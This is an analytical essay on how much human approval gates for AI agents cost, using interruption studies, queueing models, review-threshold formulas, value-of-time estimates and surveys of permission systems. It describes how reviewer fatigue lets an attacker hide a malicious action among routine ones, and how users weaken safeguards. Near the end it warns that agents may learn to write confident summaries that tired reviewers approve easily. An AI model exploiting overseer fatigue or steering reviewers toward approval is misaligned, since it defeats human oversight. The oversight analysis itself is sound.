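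These figures exclude the time participants spent answering the supervisor, so the interruptions may not have saved them time overall. Participants got one question every two minutes, or about ten per batch. If each took more than about 14 seconds to answer, they finished later than they would have without interruptions.

The result may not hold for other kinds of work. A short email is easy to resume, but a programmer may have to work out again how several files fit together. A 2010 working paper, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, contradicts both findings, reporting that interruptions lengthened the task but did not affect stress.

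Neither Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment nor the email study supports adding a fixed number of minutes to each approval request for the interruption. They give more support for counting annoyance and strain, which a time sheet would leave out.

### What the 23-minute figure measures

A much larger figure is widely cited. A UC Irvine web page about a *Forbes* article says people need over 23 minutes to "fully regain focus" after an interruption, and attributes this to Gloria Mark, who led the email study.

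The 23-minute figure, which Mark gave in an interview with Gallup, measures how long people took to return to interrupted work, not how long they took to concentrate again. Her team followed 36 office workers for three days. The workers resumed 81.9 per cent of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. In between, they typically worked on about two other tasks, and they may have spent most of that time productively.

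This reading fits an earlier observational study of 24 information workers, *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005). After an interruption, the workers usually did more than two other activities before returning to their original work. The figure is also unrelated to the 22.77 minutes in the email experiment, which is how long participants took to answer 12 emails without interruptions.

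The popular version gives absurd results when applied to approval prompts. Claude Code users commonly got dozens or hundreds of requests a day. At 23 minutes each, 50 requests would take more than 19 hours.

### Filling the wait with more agents

Some users work with other agents while they wait. Four of the 16 participants in Pu and colleagues' test said they ran several agents at once, and one described "skipping between conversations" to keep track of them.

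Running several agents at once can get more work done, but only up to a point. Suppose each agent works for ten minutes and then needs an answer that takes the user two minutes, including the time to switch. With six agents, she spends the ten minutes that one is working on answering the other five, so she has no time left for anything else. A seventh agent would only make the others wait. The practical limit is probably lower because agents don't stop at regular intervals.

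*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models how several agents should share one person's attention. In its opening example, a coding agent building a daily sales report needs to know which time zone defines a business day. Another agent, building a checkout, needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have stopped, and the same person has to answer them.

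In the model, each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search existing records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on that information. Time is divided into equal periods. In each period, the person is available with a fixed probability and can answer at most one question. The aim is to minimize the total of four losses.

| Cost | When it arises | Closest part of friction |
|---|---|---|
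| Delay | In every period until a task is finished, with a higher weight for urgent tasks | Response delay |
| Search | Each time an agent looks for the answer itself | None |
| Notification | Each time an agent sends a question | Interruption cost |
| Answering | Each time the person answers | Decision time |

An agent can keep searching for an answer after it asks the user a question. If it finds the answer before the user replies, it withdraws the question and the user doesn't have to answer, though the question may already have interrupted her.

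Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If p is the initial probability that they do, and α is the probability that one search finds an answer that is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

If p is 60 per cent and α is 50 per cent, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. After five failed searches, the sixth has about a 2 per cent chance.

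How soon the agent should give up and ask depends on the penalty for a notification. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a period of delay and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is available half the time. An agent with no other work should ask at once if the notification penalty is 1.5 or less. If the penalty is 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

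### Asking before the agent is stuck

In the model, having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask, even though it can keep busy. Suppose there is an even chance that the records contain the answer, and one search is enough to find out. The person is available half the time. A period of delay, a notification and an answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The table shows the expected total cost. In the right-hand column, the agent asks immediately but still searches if the person is away.

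| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask immediately |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first, because it would otherwise spend that period waiting for the person. If it still has other work to do, searching delays that work by a period. If it asks immediately instead, it may get the answer while it works.

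The advantage is small, at 0.05 or about 1.4 per cent. The probability that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If the penalty for a notification were 1.2 instead of 1, searching first would be slightly better. The best policy can therefore depend on the size of this penalty, which the experiments don't measure precisely.

If the agent had to stop searching once it had asked a question, it would do better to search first, at a cost of 3.60. Letting it keep searching and withdraw the question lowers the total cost, even though the person answers more often. A designer who judged an agent only by how seldom it asks would miss this benefit.

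An agent can't find permission by searching old records, so the case for asking early is simpler at an approval gate. The shop's agent asked about the testing library at 10:06, while the developer was watching. If it had also asked then about rebuilding the test database, she could have answered both requests before turning to her budget report. That would have avoided the twelve-minute response delay and the three minutes she took to find her place.

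Some requests can't be made early. The colleague couldn't review the repair until it was finished. An early request may also leave out details that the agent learns only later, such as what the database contains. The user would then approve the action with less information, and might need to review it again if circumstances changed.

### Two agents and one person

Suppose two agents can do nothing until the same person answers them. She is available in half of all periods, so she answers one question every two periods on average. Each period of delay causes a loss of 3 on the urgent task and 1 on the other.

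If she answers the urgent agent first, it waits an average of two periods and the other waits four:

3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10

In the opposite order, the expected cost of the delay is:

1 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 14

The notification and answering costs are the same in both orders, so they don't affect the choice. If each agent had its own person with the same availability, the cost would be 8. Sharing one person therefore adds at least 2 to the cost, because the less urgent task waits two more periods.

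Most tools could easily apply this rule by showing the most urgent request first. But the user or the software would have to know which task is urgent, and a list sorted by arrival time doesn't show that. The checkout agent's question may be more urgent than the sales report agent's, even if it arrived ten minutes later.

The waits grow quickly when more agents stop at the same time. The average wait is five periods with four agents and nine with eight. If a period lasts five minutes, the last of eight agents waits an average of 80 minutes. This is the same problem as a queue for a separate reviewer, except that the user created the queue by starting the agents.

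Answering the most urgent question first isn't always best when agents can search for answers themselves. Wang and colleagues give an example in which one person is always available to answer. Agent A has an urgent task and a 75 per cent chance of finding its answer in the records. Agent B has a less urgent task and only a 10 per cent chance. If these are the only two agents, the person should answer A first, although the advantage is tiny. If agent C joins them with a question that only the person can answer, she should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime and leave her free to answer C.

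This complication mostly disappears for approval requests, since only an approver can settle them. If none of the agents has other work, the approver minimizes expected loss in the model by answering requests in order of urgency, however many agents there are.

### The 864 test cases

When agents can search, finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computing. Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. They tested it on 864 invented cases with three or four tasks, varying how often the person was available, how much other work the agents had and how likely a search was to succeed. On average, its plans were 0.07 per cent worse than the best possible.

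| Policy for comparison | Average saving from the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Never search; ask the most urgent question first | 18.2% |
| Never search; ask in random order | 30.6% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 28.7% |
| Choose well for each agent but ignore delays to the others | 1.1% |

The savings of 18 to 31 per cent are relative to simple rules. Most of them seem to come from deciding sensibly when each agent should search, work or ask, since a policy that did this for each agent separately saved only slightly less. Coordination became more valuable with more agents. In separate simulations with 48 tasks, coordination saved 12.1 per cent compared with ignoring the delays to others.

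These percentages don't apply to approval gates. Two of the three simple rules do badly partly because they never search, and searching can't produce an approval. Always asking the most urgent question cost 30.9 per cent more than the best possible plan on average, but the gap was 13.2 per cent when the records were unlikely to contain the answer.

All 864 cases also used a notification cost of 0.1, while the cost of one period's delay ranged from 0.5 to 4. A user doing work that is hard to resume may lose much more than 0.1 to an interruption. The model also gives every notification on a task the same cost, regardless of how many the user has already received that day, although participants in Mark, Gudith and Klocke's experiment reported more stress after only 20 minutes of frequent questions.

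Wang and colleagues also ran a small test in which a language model chose suppliers and a program simulated the person. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, coordination reduced the average cost by 11.2 per cent compared with ignoring delays to the other agents. The results varied widely across the ten cases. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, coordination made no difference.

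Real users also often come back from a meeting and answer all the waiting questions, rather than becoming available at random for one question at a time. If the person in the two-agent example answered both questions in the same period, the expected loss from the delay would fall to 8, whichever she answered first. A user who checks her agents once an hour may therefore gain more from having all their requests ready when she arrives than from having them in the best order.

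## A review threshold worked out with and without waiting time

The simple expected-loss rule compares p × L with c, the cost of a review, and assumes a perfect reviewer who answers at once. A fuller rule drops both assumptions:

k × p × L > D + W + I

The left side is the harm that a review prevents on average. The right side is the friction, with every part converted into money. Dividing by k × L gives the review threshold, the probability of harm above which asking pays:

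p* = (D + W + I) / (k × L)

| Term | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that this kind of action is harmful | Examine a random sample of past actions, with plenty of time for each |
| L | Size of the harm, including losses to other people | Add up what similar mistakes have cost, after any recovery from backups |
| k | Catch rate | Plant harmful requests among real ones and count how many the reviewer stops |
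| D | Value of the decision time | Time the approver from opening a request to answering it |
| W | Value of what the user loses during the response delay | Record how long requests wait and what users do meanwhile |
| I | Value of the interruption cost | Compare progress on other work with and without requests, sent at random moments |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long requests have been waiting and how long reviewers spend on each one, which would give the response delay and the decision time. To measure the catch rate, it suggests replaying near misses as well as planting invented failures. Someone first judges the replayed cases with enough time and resources, and the company then compares those judgements with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

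The probability of harm is harder to measure because serious mistakes are rare. Finding no harmful actions in a sample of 3,000 past actions would only make it reasonably certain that the rate of harm is below one in 1,000.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* treats imperfect reviewers differently, assuming a fixed probability, r, that an item is still wrong after review. Review is then worthwhile when p is greater than r + c/L. This is the same rule if reviewers miss a constant share of errors. But if r stays the same regardless of the item's initial risk, perhaps because reviewers introduce mistakes, reviewing an item with a risk below r does harm even when c is zero.

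The fuller rule still leaves out false stops. If a reviewer wrongly blocks one harmless action in 100, and each block takes ten minutes to sort out at $60 an hour, false stops add about ten cents to the average cost of a request.

### A five-minute wait for a 20-second decision

Suppose an agent wants to run a command with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying work worth $2,000, so the expected loss is $2.00. A colleague of the user has to approve it, and an hour of either person's time is worth $60. If the colleague starts the review at once and finishes in 20 seconds, the review costs $0.33, which is clearly worthwhile if the colleague always judges correctly.

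Now suppose the colleague doesn't look at the request for five minutes. The user fills the time with small jobs worth half as much as her main work, so she loses $2.50. The total cost is now $2.83 and the gate no longer pays, although the command is just as dangerous and the reviewer is still perfect. (This total excludes the 17 cents she loses during the 20 seconds of the decision.) With these figures, the gate pays only if the colleague responds within three minutes and 20 seconds.

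| Reviewer and harm | Wait | Harm prevented per request | Friction per request | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, $2,000 | None | $2.00 | $0.33 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Perfect, $2,000 | 5 minutes | $2.00 | $2.83 | 1 in 706 |
| Catches 13.6%, $2,000 | None | $0.27 | $0.33 | 1 in 816 |
| Catches 13.6%, $2,000 | 5 minutes | $0.27 | $2.83 | 1 in 96 |
| Catches 13.6%, $50,000 | 5 minutes | $6.80 | $2.83 | 1 in 2,400 |

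Counting the wait raises the break-even probability by a factor of 8.5, from one in 6,000 to one in 706. A company that counted only the colleague's 20 seconds would require approval for every command with a risk above one in 6,000. For commands with a risk between those two figures, requiring approval would lose more than it saved.

The lower catch rate, which Anthropic measured among paid testers, matters almost as much as the wait. It reduces the benefit to $0.27, slightly less than the cost of the 20 seconds of review alone. At the 17 per cent catch rate the testers managed early in a session, the review would be worth $0.34, just enough to cover the decision time, but at the 5 per cent they managed after 50 or more prompts, it would be worth $0.10.

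Even a poor reviewer can be worth using when the potential harm is severe. If the command could destroy $50,000 worth of work, a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent prevents an average loss of $6.80, and the gate is worth a wait of up to about 13 minutes. At a catch rate of 5 per cent, the benefit would be $2.50, and the gate would again not be worth a five-minute wait.

The example leaves out the interruption cost. If the request also makes the colleague lose three minutes finding his place in other work, friction rises from $2.83 to $5.83, which is only $0.97 less than $6.80.

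The catch rate should count only harm that nothing else would have stopped. For example, adding reviewers like Anthropic's testers to auto mode would prevent an average loss of about one cent per request when the harm is $2,000. Even when the harm is $50,000, the benefit would be about 28 cents, less than the value of their 20 seconds.

### The delay to everyone else in the queue

The calculation so far counts only the wait of the user who made the request. When a reviewer serves many users, each review also delays the others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, include this in a model of people who check work drafted by AI. The reviewer sees roughly how risky each draft is and decides how long to spend on it. Each further minute of checking removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so the early minutes are the most useful. The reviewer should check a draft only if its probability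 of error exceeds:

π* = θ / (κ × K)

Here K is the loss from an error that escapes, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk, and θ is the loss from using an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. As the queue grows, θ rises and so does the threshold. The reviewer then checks fewer drafts, which shortens the queue somewhat. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate where the two effects balance.

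In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, risky drafts become more common. The reviewer spends longer on checks and corrections, the average wait more than doubles, and the review threshold rises from 10.6 to 32.9 per cent. A draft with a 25 per cent chance of error, which would have been checked before, now goes through unchecked. They chose these values for illustration, so the example can't predict how far a real threshold would move. But it does show a reason for skipping checks other than laziness or habituation.

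For the security officer who takes six minutes per request, a ninth request an hour added five hours of combined waiting. If users lose half of that time, and their time is worth $60 an hour, the ninth request costs them $150, on top of $6 for the officer's work. It is worth sending only if it prevents an average loss of more than $156.

Hiring a second officer would be a better remedy than raising the threshold that far. At nine requests an hour, two officers sharing the queue would cut combined waiting from nine hours to a little over one, for another $60 in staff time.

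### How extra gates can reduce protection

A gate that passes the test on its own can still leave users less safe, because its requests affect how people respond to other gates. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this with 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of them dangerous. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20 per cent.

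If the reviewer can handle 25 requests before getting tired, sending all 125 actions for review lets 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64 per cent of the actions lets 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, even though some of these are never reviewed. The paper acknowledges that this result follows from its assumption that reviewers become less reliable as they tire, a decline it hasn't measured in real people.

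An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In the simulation, when a guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time after 50 routine actions. When a guard sent only 26 per cent, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 routine actions.

Users can also turn off the gates altogether. Suppose 1,000 users' agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions a year. Existing gates cover 600 of these, and users catch 17 per cent of the harmful actions they see. A new gate would cover another 100.

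| | Harmful actions covered | Users who keep the gates | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing gates | 600 | 100% | 17% | 102 |
| New gate, no change in behaviour | 700 | 100% | 17% | 119 |
| A tenth of users turn off all gates | 700 | 90% | 17% | 107 |
| The others also read less carefully | 700 | 90% | 14% | 88 |

Considered alone, the new gate stops 17 harmful actions. But once a tenth of users leave and the rest become slightly less attentive, the gates together stop 14 fewer harmful actions than they did before the new one was added. Even if attention doesn't decline, the new gate reduces protection when more than one user in seven leaves because of it.

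The calculation assumes that the users who leave are typical. If they were already approving everything unread, their departure removes little protection and saves them time. They may also replace the prompts with a sandbox, one of the two ways Anthropic describes to avoid approval fatigue, although Anthropic says sandboxes take work to configure. But if users switch off all checks because their agents do the most work, their departure would remove more protection than the table implies.

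The most important missing figure is how many users switch off approvals for each additional prompt. It can't be calculated from Anthropic's counts of sessions without checks, but a company could estimate it by adding a prompt for a random group of users and comparing how many switch off approvals with and without the extra prompt.

Gates can also make each other more useful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers agents whose unreviewed errors spread into later actions. In its example, the best policy is to review about a fifth of all actions, even though the expected harm from one action is only a third of the cost of reviewing it. Some review is worthwhile because the harm per action grows as more actions go unreviewed.

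That result is sensitive to waiting time. By the book's formula, it would be best to review nothing if the cost of a review rose by about 19 per cent. If a review takes a minute of the approver's time, counting the user's wait as equal to another twelve seconds of that time would be enough.

### Wages as the value of waiting

Converting the wait into money requires an hourly value. Economists start from opportunity cost, the value of what the person would otherwise have done with the time. *Valuing Time in U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Regulatory Analyses* (Baxter, Robinson and Hammitt, 2017) distinguishes between time at work and people's own time. An hour at work costs the employer wages, benefits and a share of overheads such as office rent. For an hour of someone's own time, the paper recommends using take-home pay, since that is roughly what the person gives up by not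 working more.

*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) values unpaid time at $20.27 an hour. For paid time, analysts without better data double the pre-tax wage to cover benefits and overheads. Doubling the American median wage of $24.43 gives $48.86 an hour. By the same rule, the $60 in the example corresponds to a wage of $30.

The choice can reverse the result. If both people use the agent in their own time, valued at $20.27 an hour, the five-minute wait costs $0.84 and the decision $0.11. The total is $0.96, so it is again worth asking a perfect reviewer. A company that applied the rule mechanically would therefore interrupt low-paid people more often than high-paid people for the same risk. It could avoid this by using one value of time for everybody.

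Wages can also understate what a delay costs the business. The UK Department for Transport based its values for road freight on the cost of employing the driver, and scheduled revised guidance for May 2026 to reflect new evidence. A lorry driver's wage doesn't include a customer's losses from a late delivery, and the same is true of a developer's wage and the losses from customers being charged twice while the shop's repair is delayed.

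### Values from transport

Transport planners put a value on waiting when they compare the cost of a new road or bus service with the time it would save. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024) values waiting at twice the rate for personal travel in a vehicle. A 2026 comparison by Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the federal rate for local personal travel as $21.80 an hour, so an hour of waiting would be valued at $43.60.

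The higher rate may suit a user who watches a stalled agent. It is probably too high for a user who, unlike most passengers at a bus stop, has other work to do.

Experiments can use people's choices to measure how much they value avoiding a wait. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) analysed two experiments in which the ride company Lyft randomly varied prices and waiting times in 13 cities. Some customers saw a wait at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds longer than usual. The data covered 14.8 million times a customer opened the app and saw a price and a wait.

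A 1 per cent longer wait reduced demand by about 0.043 per cent, while a 1 per cent higher price reduced it by about 0.59 per cent. Lengthening the wait by 1 per cent therefore had the same effect as raising the price by about 0.073 per cent. For a $13 ride with a three-minute wait, that would be just under one cent for 1.8 seconds of extra waiting, or about $19 an hour. The study's average was $19.38 an hour in 2015 dollars.

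People valued their time more when the wait was longer, and 50 per cent more at peak commuting times than off-peak. A single hourly value may therefore understate the loss from a long approval wait. But the added waits were only a few minutes, and people who want a taxi differ from people who want a finished report. An agent's maker could run a similar experiment by randomly varying the price of a job and the time before approval.

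An unpredictable wait is worse than a fixed wait of the same average length, because the user can't plan around it. The U.S. Department of Transportation has no recommended method for valuing this unpredictability. Zang et al. (2026) calculate that, under common assumptions about mobility services, it adds at most 50% to the cost of a fixed wait. In the worked example, that would raise the $2.50 to no more than $3.75. They assume that the service follows a standard random pattern, so the limit may not hold for approvals, where the approver might answer in a minute or be gone until the next morning.

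### Delay to a deadline

When the result matters more than the user's time, a company can estimate the cost of the delay itself. Suppose the fault at the shop double-charges four customers an hour, and each mistake costs $20 in refund fees and staff time. The 45-minute wait for the release costs $60, whatever the developer does in the meantime.

When there is a deadline, the delay costs something only if it makes the result late, and the company may know only the likelihood of that before the job starts. If the wait has a 1 per cent chance of causing a missed deadline, and missing it would cost $500, the wait adds $5 to the friction, twice the value of the user's time in the example.

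An approval rule could therefore depend on the deadline as well as the risk. It might require approval for a command with a one-in-5,000 risk when nobody needs the result for hours, but not during an urgent repair.

### Charging the same minute twice

Suppose the developer works on her budget report for five minutes before seeing a request, and then needs three minutes to find her place again. If the report is as valuable as her other work, she has lost only those three minutes. Including the five-minute response delay would overstate her loss as eight minutes.

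| What the user does during a five-minute wait | Loss from the wait | Loss from the interruption | Total at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the screen | 5 minutes | None | $5.00 |
| Does small jobs worth half as much | 2.5 minutes | None, if the jobs are easy to leave | $2.50 |
| Does equally valuable work, then needs 3 minutes to resume it | None | 3 minutes | $3.00 |

The table leaves out the decision time and any loss from a late result, which are separate losses that a company should add. When the approver and the user are different people, it should also add the approver's time to the user's, because a colleague who works on the approval for 20 seconds and a user who waits five minutes both lose time.

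Double counting is harder to notice when the hourly value comes from another field. Goldszmidt and colleagues point out that some Lyft customers could read emails or get ready to leave while they waited. Their $19.38 already allows for that, so an analyst who uses it should multiply it by the whole wait. Counting only half the wait because the user did something else would apply the same discount twice.

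The opposite error is to count the same loss twice. If transport planners doubled the rate for waiting partly because people dislike it, the doubled rate already includes some of the annoyance, and a separate charge would count it again. Commuters' higher value of time probably also includes the risk of being late for work, so a company that used the commuter rate and then added the expected cost of a missed deadline could charge for the same delay twice.

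## Whether published review rules count the user's wait

Herley complained in 2009 that security designers treated users' time as free. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) make a similar complaint about research on AI agents in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They find that researchers have given remarkably little attention to the limits of the people who approve and oversee an agent's actions.

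A review rule can count friction as the reviewer's time, the user's wait or the workarounds that users adopt to avoid both. The table shows which of these forms each of 12 works counts. A form is included only if it appears in the work's decision rule, categories, results or list of things to measure. Six of the works are models of when to involve a person, and the others are an experiment, a company's list of measures, two frameworks for organisations and two surveys. One survey is by Wang and colleagues. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), the other survey, compares 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents.

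| Work | Reviewer's time or effort | User's wait | Workarounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Act or Escalate?* | Yes | No | No |
| *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* | Yes | No | No |
| *Oversight Has a Capacity* | As tiredness and false alarms | No | No |
| *Queue & AI* | Yes | Yes | No |
| *When Should Users Check?* | Yes | Only the wait for the agent | No |
| *When Should AI Agents Ask?* | Yes | Yes | No |
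| Yan's experiment | Timed | No | No |
| OpenAI's measures, from Trębacz and colleagues | Number of requests | Added delay | Found in usage records |
| *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* | Measured | Measured | Not assessed |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Measured | Measured | Not assessed |
| Michael and Roesner | Effort of setting permissions | No | Mentioned, not counted |
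| Wang and colleagues | Ranked, not timed | No | Mentioned, not counted |

All 12 published rules take some account of the reviewer's effort, but six leave out the user's wait. Only *Queue & AI* and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* weigh the response delay against the benefit of asking. *When Should Users Check?* counts the time the agent takes to redo its work but assumes that the user answers at once. None of the six models includes workarounds, although in the earlier example a new gate reduced protection if it led more than one in seven users to switch off all gates.

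These works are not a random sample. Most of them deal with the burden of human review, so they are probably more likely than other works to count the wait. Even a random sample of 12 in which half left it out would be compatible with a true share of about 21 to 79 per cent. The sample can show that some rules count the wait and how others come to omit it, but not what is routine. Establishing that would require two people to go through a complete list of published rules and independently record what each one counts.

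### Two surveys of permission systems

Wang and colleagues come closest to a complete list, with 59 papers from 2022 to April 2026, 21 widely used agent products and 26 security add-ons. Fifteen of the 21 products asked users to approve actions while the agent worked, but only five of the papers dealt with such approvals. These counts support their complaint, but they only show what researchers choose to study and don't show what those five papers measure.

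Wang and colleagues don't measure the burden either. They judge where each kind of control belongs on a chart of burden against protection, and rate approval during the run high on both. For example, they say asking an agent to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. The chart doesn't account for a user who gets only two prompts but waits an hour for each answer. Some of their figures also need checking. They write that users click through more than 90 per cent of SSL warnings without reading them. That is well above the rates Akhawe and Felt measured in Firefox and Chrome.

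Michael and Roesner began with influential papers and followed their references to find 30 candidates. They kept the 21 that described a concrete way for individual users to set permissions. Twelve of these try to reduce the user's effort, mainly in specifying permissions. Six let users write rules in ordinary language, five predict the rules from the task and its context, and one predicts them from a few of the user's past choices. Michael and Roesner classify how users state a permission, how software turns it into a rule and how it enforces the rule, but they have no category for time.

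This omission matters less for most of the proposals, because only three of the 21 rely on the user to judge actions during the run. With the others, users would seldom have to answer anything unless the software had already detected a violation.

Four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested in May and June 2026 relied on the user's approval at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking for approval. The wait therefore matters most in products whose internal rules outsiders can't inspect.

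Both surveys describe workarounds that remain in effect after the wait is over. According to Wang and colleagues, users who click "always allow" keep widening what an agent may do, and only two of the 21 products offered any way to narrow it again. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general work, couldn't withdraw file access from an old session. A user who grants access to avoid a five-minute delay may therefore lose protection for months. Neither survey estimates how many users do this.

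Adding the two surveys together would count at least seven systems twice. The surveys also go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. By August, Claude Code's auto mode was making most of these decisions by default on some plans.

### A model that charges nothing for a necessary request

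The model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* accounts for the reviewer's fatigue but not the user's wait. The paper divides its 125 coding-agent actions into three groups and gives each decision a penalty in points.

| Type of action | Number | Penalty if the agent goes ahead | Penalty if the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

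The penalty is one point for a false alarm and zero for asking about an action that needs approval, however long the answer takes. To include the wait, a company would add the same number of points to every figure in the last column. If it added more than five, even software that classified every action correctly would score better if it stopped asking about the 52 actions in the middle row.

Whether a real wait is worth five points depends on how much money a point represents. Suppose a false alarm, which counts as one point, takes 20 seconds of a colleague's time, or $0.33 at $60 an hour. A wait that costs the user $2.50 is then worth 7.5 points, enough to let all 52 actions through without approval. But the worst mistake, at 50 points, would then cost only $16.67. If the worst mistake costs $2,000, a point is worth $40 and the same wait is worth about 0.06 points, too little to change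 the decision on any of the 52 actions. The penalties aren't measured in money or time, so the model doesn't show whether leaving out the wait matters.

The software in the paper could catch every dangerous action only by sending nearly every safe one for approval too. That looks acceptable when a catastrophe counts as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio the paper describes as a choice.

Reviewers may also disagree about which requests are worth waiting for. In the paper, a language model labeled the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. It considered 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. If all the remaining actions needed approval and each answer took five minutes, users would wait a total of 6 hours and 40 minutes under the cautious standard and 3 hours and 10 minutes under the pragmatic one. A company that chooses between these standards only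 by their risk may not notice that its choice also affects how long users wait.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* builds on two earlier models of when software should pass a case to a person. As it describes them, DeCCaF accounts for the fact that some errors are worse than others and limits how many cases each reviewer can take, while FALCON accounts for reviewer fatigue. A limit on cases protects the reviewer's time but doesn't by itself account for how long the user waits. If a reviewer can take 80 requests a day, a request counts the same toward that limit whether it is answered at 9:05 or 16:55.

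### Oversight duties in law and finance

The EU AI Act treats human oversight as a duty. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against trusting the system too much, interpret its output, and intervene or reverse or override the output when necessary. The summary does not cover how quickly overseers respond or what users lose while they wait.

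A list of abilities leaves each company to decide how often an agent should stop, so it doesn't amount to an instruction to ignore the wait. Mitchell and colleagues make a different criticism, that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet such requirements at every decision.

American banks can't rely on the federal guidance on model risk either. The version the banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026. The draft proposes five levels of autonomy instead. At the middle level, a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. A loan agent at this level would fill in an application but pause before each write to the bank's systems. One level up, the agent handles the whole task and asks for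 help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

At the highest level, nobody approves actions as they happen. The draft's example is a system that accepts or declines card payments within milliseconds. The wait evidently influenced that choice, since a shopper can't stand at the till while a bank employee reviews the payment. But a bank that chooses a level by judgement doesn't have to state how long a wait it would accept.

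The draft proposes measuring how quickly a person takes over from an agent. The purpose is safety, since a slow handover is evidence of a weak control whether or not any user lost time.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, similarly warns that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. It recommends tracking how long requests have been waiting, which would help a company notice this early. The same records would show how long users waited, so a company that keeps them for safety could estimate much of its friction with little extra work.

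### What OpenAI monitors

Trębacz and colleagues list the friction measures that OpenAI monitors for Codex's automated reviewer. These measures include how often the agent asks to act outside its sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or rejects the request, how much delay this adds, how often users override a decision, and which commands the reviewer flags most.

OpenAI also found workarounds in its internal records. A sizable minority of users had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. Python can run almost any program, so this rule removes most of the protection. One user had permanently approved a command that starts another Codex session with the checks off.

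OpenAI's list covers friction more fully than any of the six models, but the post gives no figures for the added delay or the overrides. Its main usability measure, how often the reviewer approved requests that users had also approved, doesn't include time. Average delays could also hide the waits that matter most. If three of 720 requests still go to the user and one of them waits ten hours, the overall average rises by only 50 seconds and the median doesn't change.

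Asking users how much time they lose would not be a good substitute. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced developers who thought the tools had made them more productive.

### When other people bear the harm

A company might have good reasons to leave the wait out of its rule. The user who skips an approval gets the result sooner, but customers or colleagues may suffer any harm that results. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that no one oversee an agent if they benefit from its output being approved. By the same reasoning, a company may not want the user's impatience to influence the review threshold.

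But the company can count the user's wait without giving it equal weight. The table returns to the $2,000 example with a perfect reviewer and shows how the threshold changes if the company counts only part of the $2.50 the user loses by waiting.

| Weight given to the user's wait | Friction per request | Break-even probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.33 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 10% | $0.58 | 1 in 3,429 |
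| 50% | $1.58 | 1 in 1,263 |
| Full | $2.83 | 1 in 706 |

Giving the user's wait a weight of even 10 per cent raises the chance of harm at which review becomes worthwhile by 75 per cent. A command with a one-in-1,000 chance of harm is worth reviewing as long as the weight is below about two-thirds. A company that leaves out the wait in effect gives it a weight of zero, and it should be able to defend that choice.

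Delay can also harm other people, as it did the online shop's customers. A rule that counts their losses from a bad repair should also count their losses from a late one.

### Time to think

Some friction is useful because it makes people think. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that the software prompt them at important moments to say what evidence would change their minds. Reviewers could also look at related actions together. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on approvals from tired users, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. Reducing friction for its own sake could therefore make oversight worse.

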